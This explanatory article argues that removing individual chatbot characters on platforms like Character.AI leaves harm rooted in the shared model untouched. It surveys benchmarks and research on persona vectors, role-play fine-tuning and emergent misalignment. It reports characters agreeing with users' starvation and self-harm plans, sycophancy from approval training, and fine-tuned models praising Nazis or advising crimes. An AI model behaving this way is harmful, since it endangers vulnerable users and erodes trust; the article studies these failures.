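# Why Removing Individual Chatbots Does Not Fix the Model Behind Them

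## What is a chatbot character, and what does deleting one remove?

A chatbot character is a persona that people can chat with online, such as a detective from a novel, a celebrity, a therapist or a jealous boyfriend. On character platforms, users write these personas, usually by filling in a form, and publish them for strangers to chat with. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson) treats this public sharing as the key feature of such platforms. It separates them from companion apps like Replika, which offer each user one persona or a few.

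Character.AI, which dates from 2021, is among the largest platforms for chatbot characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) puts the number of its user-made characters at more than 10 million, while *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) gives 18 million by 2025. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of over 20 million monthly users in October 2024. Similar products include Chai, JanitorAI and Meta's AI Studio, whose characters people reach through Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

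When a character causes harm, the platform usually deletes it. Deleting one or more characters is called a takedown. A single language model, called the underlying model, generates the replies for many of these millions of characters, so the effect of a takedown depends on how much of a character is specific to it and how much comes from the model.

### How a platform produces a reply

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. For example, *CharacterFlywheel*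 (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built its character model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, for social chat over 15 versions.

The model's weights stay fixed while people chat. The same model can play a pirate in one window and a tutor in the next because it receives different text. Each time a user sends a message, the platform builds the model's input by joining three pieces of text end to end: the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions; the character definition, in which the creator describes whom the model should play; and the chat history, including the new message. Nie and colleagues write the input in this form. JanitorAI's glossary for new users, *What is JLLM?*, says that "everything — yes, even bots — is just a prompt."

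In symbols, the reply y is a random draw from a probability distribution:

y ~ p(y | s, c, h; θ)

Here, s is the system prompt, c is the character definition, h is the chat history, and θ (theta) stands for the model's weights. The vertical bar means "given". Because the model samples its reply from a probability distribution, the same message can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next.

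Platforms may also use filters, which are mostly classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "acceptable" and "sexual content". Some filters check the user's message before it reaches the underlying model. Output filters check the reply and can block it before the user sees it. Meta's system does both, according to Nie and colleagues. Blocking a reply does not change the probabilities in the formula.

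The amount of text in c varies widely. Character.AI's form has space for a name, a short description, a greeting that opens the chat, a long description of up to 500 letters and a free-form definition of up to 32,000. Lee and Joseph, who gathered data from about three million character pages, found a long description on only 33% of the characters in their sample and a definition on only 4%. The figure for definitions may be too low, because the data was copied from web pages that don't display most characters' full definitions. Still, many characters seem to consist of little more than a name, a subtitle and an opening scene. A character called Sherlock Holmes needs no more than that, because the model learned about the pipe, the violin and the manner of speaking in training, and those details are stored in θ.

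Even a long definition has to share space with the conversation. Chai's guide for outside developers, Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, calls the developer's model the "engine" for about five million characters and gives a default input of 512 tokens, or under 400 words. The persona always stays in the input but can fill at most half of it, and the software cuts off any excess. The creator's sample dialogue drops out line by line as the real conversation grows. Most platforms now allow much longer inputs, but in a long chat there, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies also make up more and more of the text that shapes the next reply.

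Some parts of a character's page have no effect on its replies. The *Bot Creation Guide* by Faylua, a JanitorAI creator, explains that the public biography and search tags on that site only help people find the character. The personality sheet, scenario, first message and sample dialogue shape its behavior.

### What a takedown changes

A platform with a million characters stores a million character definitions, one system prompt and, in the simplest case, one set of weights. Taking down a character deletes one definition. For every other character, the probability of each possible reply to each possible message stays the same, because the system prompt, the weights and that character's own definition are unchanged.

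Deleting c is enough if the harm came from c. If a definition tells the model to impersonate a real teenager, deleting the definition stops the harm it causes. Other harm comes from a disposition, which is a tendency of the underlying model to respond in a certain way across many characters and conversations. A model might, for example, tend to agree with whatever a distressed user proposes. That tendency is in θ, so takedowns do not change it.

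Let nᵢ be the number of conversations that character i has in a month, and rᵢ the share of them that contain harm. The platform's monthly total of harmful conversations is the sum of nᵢ × rᵢ over all characters, and the prevalence of harm is that total divided by the number of all conversations. Deleting character i removes at most nᵢ × rᵢ harmful conversations a month. It removes fewer if someone publishes a new character that does the same thing (replacement) or if users carry the same conversations to another service (displacement). A change to s or θ can change every rᵢ at once, for better or worse.

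Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a month, and one in a thousand contains harm. One of its characters has 50,000 of those conversations, and one in ten contains harm. Removing the character would prevent at most 5,000 of the service's 100,000 harmful conversations, while halving the average rate would prevent 50,000. These numbers are invented, and removing a character that was popular and harmful enough would prevent more harm than halving the average rate. Real harm rates are hard to obtain. Researchers approximate them with an unsafety score, the share of test questions to which a character or model gives an unsafe answer, which Wei and colleagues calculated for 16 platforms.

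### Characters with weights of their own

A developer can also build a character into the model's weights by fine-tuning. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these personas from the ones that a creator builds by prompt, as above. The paper says that fine-tuning gives a more faithful performance but needs too much data and computing power for users who want to make a character quickly.

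Deleting a fine-tuned character does remove some weights. If the developer trained a full copy of the model for that persona, deletion removes the whole copy. Another method, which uses less compute, trains a small add-on called an adapter, which the software combines with the shared weights whenever the character is in use. If Δ is the adapter, replies come from p(y | s, c, h; θ + Δ), and a takedown removes both Δ and c. With either method, the original θ stays in service.

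Lee and Joseph write that Character.AI users make characters "via prompting and/or lightweight fine-tuning", while Deng and colleagues classify the platform as prompt-based. The creation tools that Lee and Joseph list are all text fields, so the prompt-based description is probably right for nearly all of the platform's characters.

### When there is more than one model

"The shared model" is a simplification too. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says that all four companies eSafety questioned ran a mix of models. Some of these models have special uses. Chai uses a different model to reply when a user's message trips a filter, and Character.AI had a separate model, with extra guardrails, for users under 18. Meta tests each new version of its model on a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, while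 a second group keeps the current one. Two people can therefore talk to the same character in the same week and get replies from different versions of the model.

On some platforms, users can choose which model runs a character. JanitorAI has a free default model, but a creator can let users run a character on outside models instead. Since July 2026, paying subscribers have also been able to switch among third-party models inside the site, as JanitorAI's *janitor+ Router* describes.

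The formula still holds if we replace θ with θₖ, the weights of whichever model handles the conversation. Taking down a character still changes none of these weights. But a company that retrains one model fixes only the conversations that run on it, and JanitorAI cannot retrain a model that someone else owns.

### One character from creation to deletion

Coach Brandt is a hypothetical character on a platform that combines the practices of several real ones. His creator describes him as a retired rowing coach who is blunt, hates excuses and wants you to win. She adds a greeting ("You're late. Shoes on.") and a few lines of sample dialogue. She writes nothing about food.

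The platform runs its classifiers on the character's definition. Meta's system automatically rejects a new character that fails any required safety rule and sends ambiguous cases to a human reviewer. Coach Brandt passes easily. On JanitorAI, new characters start out private, so his creator has to make him public before anyone else can talk to him.

Some weeks later, a user tells the coach that she has eaten nothing for two days. The coach praises her discipline. The output filter misses the reply because no single word in it looks alarming. She reports the coach, and a moderator reads the exchange and deletes the character. Its page now shows an error message. If the platform works like JanitorAI, the user's chat list labels the character "Deleted or Privated". JanitorAI's *Deleted or Private Bots* explains that the same label appears when a creator withdraws a character. The platform may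 also blocklist the character to stop people from recreating it, as Character.AI promised to do after one group of removals, in a statement that Futurism quoted.

Quite a lot remains:

- The underlying model, with whatever tendency it has to cheer on a user who is starving herself when it plays someone tough. The definition asked for bluntness. The praise for fasting came from the model's reading of what a blunt coach would say.
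- The system prompt and the filter that let the reply through.
- Every other strict coach, drill sergeant and ballet teacher on the platform.
- Traces of his conversations in later versions of the model. eSafety found that Character.AI, Chai and Nomi, a companion app, all used people's chats to fine-tune their models. Meta does this too, though it caps any one character at 3% of the conversations it selects. Deleting the character does not undo training that has already taken place.
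- Any copy of the definition that the creator or another user has kept.

Users can lose something harmless when a character is removed. Blockchain.News, summarizing a Character.AI announcement, reports that removals affected people's access to their earlier chats. Character.AI also reserves the right, in a privacy policy reproduced by the archive ConductAtlas, to keep a shared character active even after its creator has deleted her account.

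### Three levels of measure

The moderator's decision was a character-level measure, meaning an action on one character. Other such measures include warnings, age limits, and hiding the character. Chai told eSafety that it removed characters from its public feed and default search when its classifiers flagged them as inappropriate for children. Hiding a character lowers n because fewer people come across it, but those who still chat with it get the same replies as before.

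A service-level measure applies to every conversation without changing the model. Examples are a new system prompt, a better filter or an age limit for the whole service. Nomi told eSafety that it had added a hidden instruction to every companion to reject child sexual exploitation and the encouragement of self-harm, though eSafety did not test what companies told it. An instruction like this takes effect at once and covers characters that nobody has reported yet. On Coach Brandt's platform, a line about eating disorders in the system prompt would have applied to the ballet teachers as well. But the instruction is only text in the model's input, and models do not always follow it. At the start of Meta's project, 26.6% of replies broke the instructions for the character, and after many rounds of training 5.8% still did. Those instructions concerned personality more than safety, but a safety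 rule in the system prompt also relies on the model's ability to follow instructions. An age limit reduces the audience without changing the replies. Character.AI introduced one on 25 November 2025, when it barred under-18s from open-ended chat, according to eSafety's guide to the app.

A model-level measure changes the model itself or the way it computes. The company can retrain or replace the model, which changes the weights θ. It can also leave the weights alone and steer the model's internal activations by adjusting the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token. Meta's engineers use direct preference optimization, a form of fine-tuning that takes pairs of replies and makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Nie and colleagues describe it as a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes. Such a patch could make praise for fasting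 less likely from every character that runs on the model, including characters not yet written.

Replacing the model also changes characters that had nothing wrong with them. When Character.AI retired several models in 2026 and replaced them with a set called PipSqueak 2, users filled its forum with complaints. One user told 404 Media that the new model felt generic and tended to narrate action without taking much part in the dialogue (*‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*).

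## How much of the harm comes from the character, and how much from the model?

Wei and colleagues ran the first large safety test of character platforms. They questioned 3,200 characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI, SpicyChat and PolyBuzz. On each platform they picked 100 of the most popular characters and another 100 at random from the default listing.

The 5,000 questions came from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of risky requests in 16 categories such as fraud, defamation and illegal activities. Wei and colleagues used only the collection's "attack enhanced" questions, which are harder for a model to handle safely. They shuffled these into 100 lists of 50 and gave one list to each popular character, then reshuffled them for the random characters. They started a new chat for each question so that earlier messages couldn't influence the answer. They asked each question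 twice in a row, partly because some characters always start with a fixed reply, and judged the two answers together.

The classifier MD-Judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 5, and answers rated 3 or higher counted as unsafe. Its labels matched the researchers' on 85% of a sample of 500 answers. Wei and colleagues didn't count sexual content against characters that are allowed to produce it.

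On average, the platforms' characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. LoveScape had the lowest rate, just under 39%, and Joyland the highest, at 80%. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, averaged 17.7% on the same questions, and none reached 25%. On questions that invite unfair portrayals of a group or that spread false beliefs, the general-purpose models' rate was close to zero, while the median platform's was about 60%.

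### Differences between characters on one platform

Even if every character on a platform were equally unsafe, their scores would differ by chance, because each character answered only 50 questions. Those scores would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated sets of 50 coin tosses. Wei and colleagues used a chi-square test to compare the real scores with that distribution. The scores on all 16 platforms departed from it, and the probability of so large a departure by chance was below 0.001. As a check, they split the general models' answers into 100 imaginary characters with 50 questions each, and those scores did follow the binomial distribution.

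The character matters. To find out which traits go with unsafe answers, the researchers subtracted each platform's average unsafety score from the scores of its characters. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters scored about 13 percentage points above their platform's average, while humble, optimistic and diplomatic ones scored about 10 points below it. Occupation mattered too, with villains, members of criminal groups and sex workers more than 15 points above average. Characters who dislike the user were 5 points above, and child characters about 10 below. Race made almost no difference. We can't add these figures together because the traits overlap (most villains are also cruel), but the patterns were regular enough for Wei and colleagues to train a classifier that picks out the less safe characters.

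Users probably expect a villain to insult them, but they may not expect him to give fraud advice that would work in the real world. The higher scores covered such answers too.

Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight, and the largest gaps were about 10 points. Popular characters also have far more conversations, so an average over characters probably understates how often users get unsafe answers.

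### How much would deleting the worst characters help?

Suppose a platform has an average unsafety score of 65.1% and deletes every character that scores more than one standard deviation above it. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Wei and colleagues use the same cut-off to label a character "unsafer". They plot the spread of scores on each platform but don't give a standard deviation, so the figure of 12 points used below is an assumption.

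If the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the average of the remaining characters is:

μ − σ × φ(1) / Φ(1) = 65.1 − 12 × 0.242 / 0.841 ≈ 61.6

Here μ is the old average, σ is the standard deviation, φ(1) is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation above its middle, and Φ(1) is the share of the curve below that point. Deleting 16% of the platform's characters lowers its average by about 3.5 points.

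Even that is too optimistic, because some of the deleted characters were no worse than average and had drawn an unlucky list of questions. For a character whose true rate is 65.1%, the standard deviation due to luck on 50 questions is √(0.651 × 0.349 / 50), or about 6.7 points. Variances, which are squared standard deviations, add up, so luck accounts for about 45 of the observed variance of 12² = 144. The remaining 99, or 68% of the total, reflects real differences between characters. We should therefore expect only 68% of the improvement, or about 2.4 points, to be real.

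The result depends on the assumed spread:

| Assumed standard deviation | Fall in measured average | Fall after allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 12 points | 3.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 15 points | 4.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 points | 5.8 points | 5.1 points |

Stricter deletion doesn't change the result much. With a standard deviation of 12, a platform that kept only the safest 16% of its characters would still average about 53%.

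These calculations assume that every character has the same number of conversations. Suppose instead that popular characters average 70.1% and the others 60.1%, which is about the largest gap that Wei and colleagues found. Assume also that popular characters have 90% of the conversations. The average across conversations is then 69.1% before any deletions. The same cut-off removes 26% of the popular characters and 6% of the others, and the average falls by about 4.6 points, or 3 after allowing for luck. Deletion works slightly better here because it mostly removes characters that people use.

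The deleted characters would have had almost a quarter of all conversations, so the effect of deleting them depends a lot on what their users do next. If those users all stopped chatting, the number of unsafe answers would fall by about 27%. If they all moved to the remaining characters, the number would fall by only about 4%. Both figures assume that nobody recreates the deleted characters.

### Why the gap with general models doesn't settle the question

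The platforms' average is 47 points higher than the general models' average, far more than any deletion in the table could remove. The two groups also differed in several ways other than the models, so worse models may not explain the whole gap.

The general models weren't playing characters. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared the same models with and without a persona and found that those with a persona were at first more likely to comply with harmful requests. The difference shrank as the conversation went on. Wei and colleagues started a new chat for every question, so they tested characters when this effect is probably strongest.

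Platforms also differ in their system prompts, their filters and the kinds of characters people publish on them. Any of these differences could partly explain why Joyland's score is 41 points higher than LoveScape's. The general models ran without a platform's system prompt.

Part of the gap may well come from the models. Many platforms fine-tune their models for role-play, and *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) found that this can make a model less safe. After fine-tuning on role-play data, Llama 3 8B's average score on three safety tests fell from 95.1 to 83.3, where higher is safer. Fine-tuned models had trouble refusing harmful requests both when playing Stephen Hawking and when playing the villain Gaston, so deleting the Gaston character would not make the Hawking character any safer.

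The 65.1% is also a poor guide to how often harm occurs in ordinary conversations, because the questions were deliberately hard and few people ask a chatbot character how to launder money. Single questions can't reveal harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as a character gradually starting to support a user's plan to stop eating.

### Running the same characters on several models

A better test would take a set of characters and run every one of them on each of several models, with the same questions, system prompt and filters throughout. Statisticians call this a crossed experiment. It produces a grid of unsafety scores, and each score has four parts:

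uᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + dᵢⱼ

Here, uᵢⱼ is the score of character i on model j, and m is the average of the whole grid. The character effect, aᵢ, is the character's average across all models minus m. The model effect, bⱼ, is the model's average across all characters minus m. The remainder, dᵢⱼ, is the interaction, or harm specific to one combination of character and model. For example, the fictional rowing coach from the previous section might be harmless on one model and praise fasting on another. If a varies a lot between characters and b hardly varies between models, the harm comes mostly from the character, and if the reverse is true, it comes mostly from the model.

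In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind, though not with characters from a platform. They wrote 25 personality descriptions of about 50 words each and gave them to four models as system prompts. Some turned one trait up or down, such as conscientiousness, others combined several traits or portrayed a psychopath or a narcissist, and one was neutral. They then asked the models roughly 380 harmful questions on subjects such as violence, privacy and medicine, and a classifier judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for some of the personalities.

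| Personality | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 27.6 | 53.3 | 38.3 | 48.3 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| High agreeableness | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Neutral | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Average of the 24 others | 17.3 | 31.6 | 25.2 | 28.9 |

By the formula, personality accounts for about 72% of the variance in the published scores, the model for 13% and the interaction for 15%, excluding the neutral personality. The personalities also ranked similarly across models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. The neutral personality is a system prompt like the others, but it scored below 11% on every model, so describing a personality doesn't in itself make a model unsafe, and the content of the description matters.

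This is the strongest evidence that harm comes from characters, but we can't assume the 72% holds for Character.AI. Li and colleagues chose extreme personalities on purpose, which inflates the character's share. A platform full of shy classmates and friendly wizards would probably show less variation between characters. All four models had also gone through ordinary instruction training, and none was a platform's own role-play model. More varied models would raise the model's share.

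The harm from a character also depends on the model. The same description of a disagreeable personality led to unsafe answers to 11.3% of the questions on Llama 3.1 8B and 47.8% on Qwen3.5 27B. A moderator could not have known from the description alone which rate to expect.

Deletion can also work poorly when the character accounts for a large share of the harm. Gemma 3 27B averages 31.6% across 24 personalities. Deleting the four worst, or one in six, lowers the average to 27.5%, while running all 24 on Llama 3.1 8B gives 17.3%. To get the same result on Gemma by deletion, a platform would have to remove about half of the personalities. So many scored high on Gemma that many high scorers remained after a few were removed, whereas changing the model lowered nearly every personality's score.

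Changing the model can also make things worse or help only a little. Moving the same personalities from Llama to Gemma would nearly double the average, while switching from Qwen3.5 27B to the smaller Qwen3.5 model would lower it by less than 4 points, no more than deletion would.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of models in 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character matched to that user and a scenario that could lead to harm. The harms included manipulation and control, self-harm, and hate speech. Another model played the user and was instructed to pressure the character. The model under test saw only the character's name, description and personality, plus the conversation so far.

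Across the same 1,300 settings, the ten models' average share of unsafe conversations ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. The standard deviation of these averages is about 15 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the four models that Li and colleagues tested. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that the choice of model can matter as much as whether the character is a saint or a psychopath.

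Each character in *CompanionSafe* appears in only one setting, with its own user and scenario, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the character. The conversations also differed between models, because the simulated user reacted to whatever the model had just written.

On average across the ten models, the share of conversations that were unsafe rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. Only 16% of the unsafe seven-exchange conversations had gone wrong in the character's first reply. The safest models got just slightly worse. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 1.2% to 5.4%, while Qwen3-32B went from 23.0% to 57.9%. A test that stops after one question can therefore make models look more alike than they are.

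Nobody seems to have published a crossed experiment with a platform's real characters and its own model, though at least part of one would be feasible. Deng and colleagues collected the public details of 500 popular Character.AI characters and rebuilt them on GPT-4.1 for a study of users' emotions. Of the 102 participants, 91% said that the characters performed at least as well as they had expected from earlier experience. The rebuilt characters were still approximations, because the researchers had to generate the backstories with GPT-5, and all the chats used one model. Running the same 500 characters on several models would show how much ordinary, popular characters differ once the model is held constant. Including the platform's own model would require the company's cooperation or many hours of chatting through its website.

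### Longer conversations on live platforms

Researchers outside the companies can hold the model roughly constant by testing several characters on one platform. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested three Character.AI characters: Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader. All ran on PipSqueak 2, the platform's default model at the time. The study also tested Replika and four general-purpose chatbots.

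A language model played six users in a suicidal crisis, ranging from teenagers to an elderly person. The user was thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and had begun to plan it in the other half. Each conversation lasted 20 turns. A second model then counted "red flags" in the replies, such as minimizing the danger, agreeing with harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care. One reply could contain several.

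The three Character.AI characters and Replika all averaged between 12.0 and 17.4 red flags per conversation, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. A best friend and a bully on the same model therefore differed by at most 5.4 red flags, while each had at least 9.9 more than GPT-5.5. This is consistent with a problem in the model, or in something else that all of Character.AI's characters share. The best friend and the therapist would still have been far worse than the safest general chatbots if the platform had deleted the bully.

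However, three characters are a small sample, and the general chatbots weren't playing a companion. They also had their own system prompts and filters. Role-play is a less likely explanation for the whole gap, though, because Grok 4.3, a general chatbot, averaged 12.0 red flags in its default mode, without any companion character.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026) avoided hostile characters in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, an eating disorder or ties to the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist reviewed the user descriptions. Each simulated user got to know the companion over 40 exchanges, then went through risky scenarios of up to 15 turns, such as planning to skip meals or asking for help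 with a violent fantasy. There were 25 scenarios in all.

On Replika, 15.2% of the 1,674 replies were harmful. Juneja and Lomidze then repeated the procedure on Character.AI. Because characters such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully" could have inflated the results, they picked two widely used neutral characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". Of the 1,586 replies, 35.7% were harmful.

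Most of the harm came from agreement. When a simulated user on Replika felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, the companion promised support "in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." On Character.AI, 60% of the characters' sympathetic or encouraging replies to users who said they intended to do something dangerous were harmful. Playing a boyfriend doesn't require a character to support such plans. The characters were kind, and a moderator looking for cruelty or threats in their definitions would have had no reason to delete them.

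Neither the 35.7% nor Wei and colleagues' 65.1% is an estimate of prevalence. Juneja and Lomidze designed the scenarios to bring out harm, and the simulated users kept returning to the subject. GPT-5 labelled each reply as harmful or not, which doesn't distinguish a careless remark from encouragement to self-harm. Its labels matched human judgment on 86.8% of the 250 Replika exchanges the researchers checked. The difference between the two services could come from their models, their prompts, their filters or the characters themselves.

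Testing two neutral characters also can't show how much worse a hostile one would have been. Running "Alice the Bully" through the same 25 scenarios would give a first estimate of how much her definition adds to a rate already above one in three.

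## Why do many characters built on one model misbehave in similar ways?

The two romantic characters that Juneja and Lomidze tested on Character.AI often encouraged dangerous plans. Habits like this can appear in many characters because the characters share one set of weights. Pretraining on web text teaches the model many personas, and fine-tuning makes some of them easier to bring out than others. Many companies then train the model to favor behavior that scores well on a measure such as user approval.

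### A stock of personas

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, including doctors, internet trolls and fictional murderers. It predicts the next line better if it keeps track of who is speaking. After pretraining, the model can continue a text in any of these voices, and a character definition makes one voice more likely than the rest.

Researchers look for these personas in the model's activations. At each layer of the network, the activations for one token form a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find the direction in this space that corresponds to a trait, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

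1. Instruct the model to show a trait, such as cruelty, and have it answer a set of questions. Do the same with instructions to show the opposite.
2. Have a second model score the answers, and keep only coherent ones that follow the instructions.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the cruel answers, then over the kind ones.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

The persona vector is v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻, where h̄⁺ is the average activation for answers with the trait and h̄⁻ is the average for answers without it. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 3), the persona vector would be (4, −1). The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets of answers share, such as grammar and subject.

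To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer and α is the strength of the steering. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. *PERSONA* (2026) showed both effects in its experiments, and trait scores rose steadily as α increased. Traits the model already showed strongly, such as dependability, had little room to rise.

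*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering had its largest effects on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Seventeen of the traits were ways a clinician might behave. Both models were empathetic and trustworthy by default, but steering could bring out premature reassurance and inappropriate intimacy.

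The standard method failed for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil answers that the first step requires. Zeng and colleagues then took an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model. This brought out the trait, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. A model that refuses to play an evil character may therefore still have the capacity to act like one.

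Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when such personas form. They extracted vectors from 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, even though the vectors' direction changed considerably as pretraining continued. Later training made the evil and sycophantic personas harder to bring out, mostly during direct preference optimization, but did not remove them.

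Persona vectors are only a rough picture of what a character definition does. Li and colleagues found that prompting and steering changed the activations in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.20, where 1 would mean the same direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviors and found that a larger difference between the two averages did not predict better steering. But Li and colleagues also compared how the trait vectors relate to one another within each of four models, and these patterns correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 between models. That may be one reason why the same personalities tended to be the unsafe ones on every model in their experiment.

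### How narrow training changes behavior broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code and got no warning about it. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

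The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the users asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. That model behaved normally in the standard tests, so the code alone did not explain the effect. The effect seemed to depend on the kind of speaker the original examples implied, one who would slip flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice in the same areas did not have this effect.

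The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This second network breaks activations down into a small number of "features" from a set of 2.1 million. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning, picked out the 1,000 that had increased most, and steered the model with each of them. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly, and the strongest of these was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary web text is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. It was also highly active on prompts that give a model a persona to play in order to get around its safety training.

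Wang and colleagues' explanation for the result is that training on bad advice can succeed by strengthening one of several personas the model learned in pretraining that give bad advice. Those personas also have other habits, so the model's behavior changes in areas the training data didn't cover.

#### Replications and failures

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. After training on good advice in the same areas, the rate never exceeded 0.5%. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B, a "harmful jailbreak persona", raised the rate from almost zero to 62% without any harmful training. Steering randomly chosen features had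 almost no effect.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) caused misalignment with human-written answers to chemistry questions on an internet forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment than those with the most upvotes, though both caused some. The two studies' results on human writing may differ because forum posts, like the generated pairs, consist of questions and answers. If so, a novel about a murderer is less risky as training data than a chat log in which the murderer answers questions.

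The effect also varies a lot between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out questions from the area of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad behavior before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. For example, a rise from 10% to 55% gives Δ = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also became less capable, so part of its score may reflect mistakes rather than bad behavior. The fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of the network in Qwen3.8 than in the other models, which may be why its score is near zero.

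The measurements are disputed. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that unclear concepts and fragile test sets have led researchers to read too much into studies of emergent misalignment, deception and sycophancy. Domingues and colleagues note that misalignment rates can shift substantially when a different model judges the same answers. Such shifts may well explain small differences between models, but they are unlikely to explain a drop from 35% with bad training data to below 1% with good data.

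Character platforms don't deliberately train on bad car advice, so these experiments don't measure how much harm a platform's own role-play data causes. *Beware of Your Po!* did find that models became less safe after fine-tuning on such data. The experiments show that a company can change how thousands of characters behave on subjects that aren't in its training data.

### What training on approval rewards

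Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of example answers. The model writes a reply, the reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score may come from users' ratings or from engagement, such as whether the user keeps chatting. Several character companies fine-tune their models on users' conversations. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

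A standard result shows why such training affects many characters. Suppose training maximizes the average score but also penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply is:

p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

x is the whole input, including the character definition, y is a reply, and R is the reply's score. ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the penalty for moving away from the old model. If users score agreement 0.5 points higher than disagreement, and β is 0.25, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

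Training can make all of a model's characters more agreeable while preserving the differences between them. In a hypothetical example, a gentle boyfriend character agrees with a user's risky plan 20% of the time before training and 65% after, while a stern doctor character goes from 5% to 28%. Engagement scores could similarly reward escalation across characters if jealous scenes or increasingly dramatic plots keep people writing.

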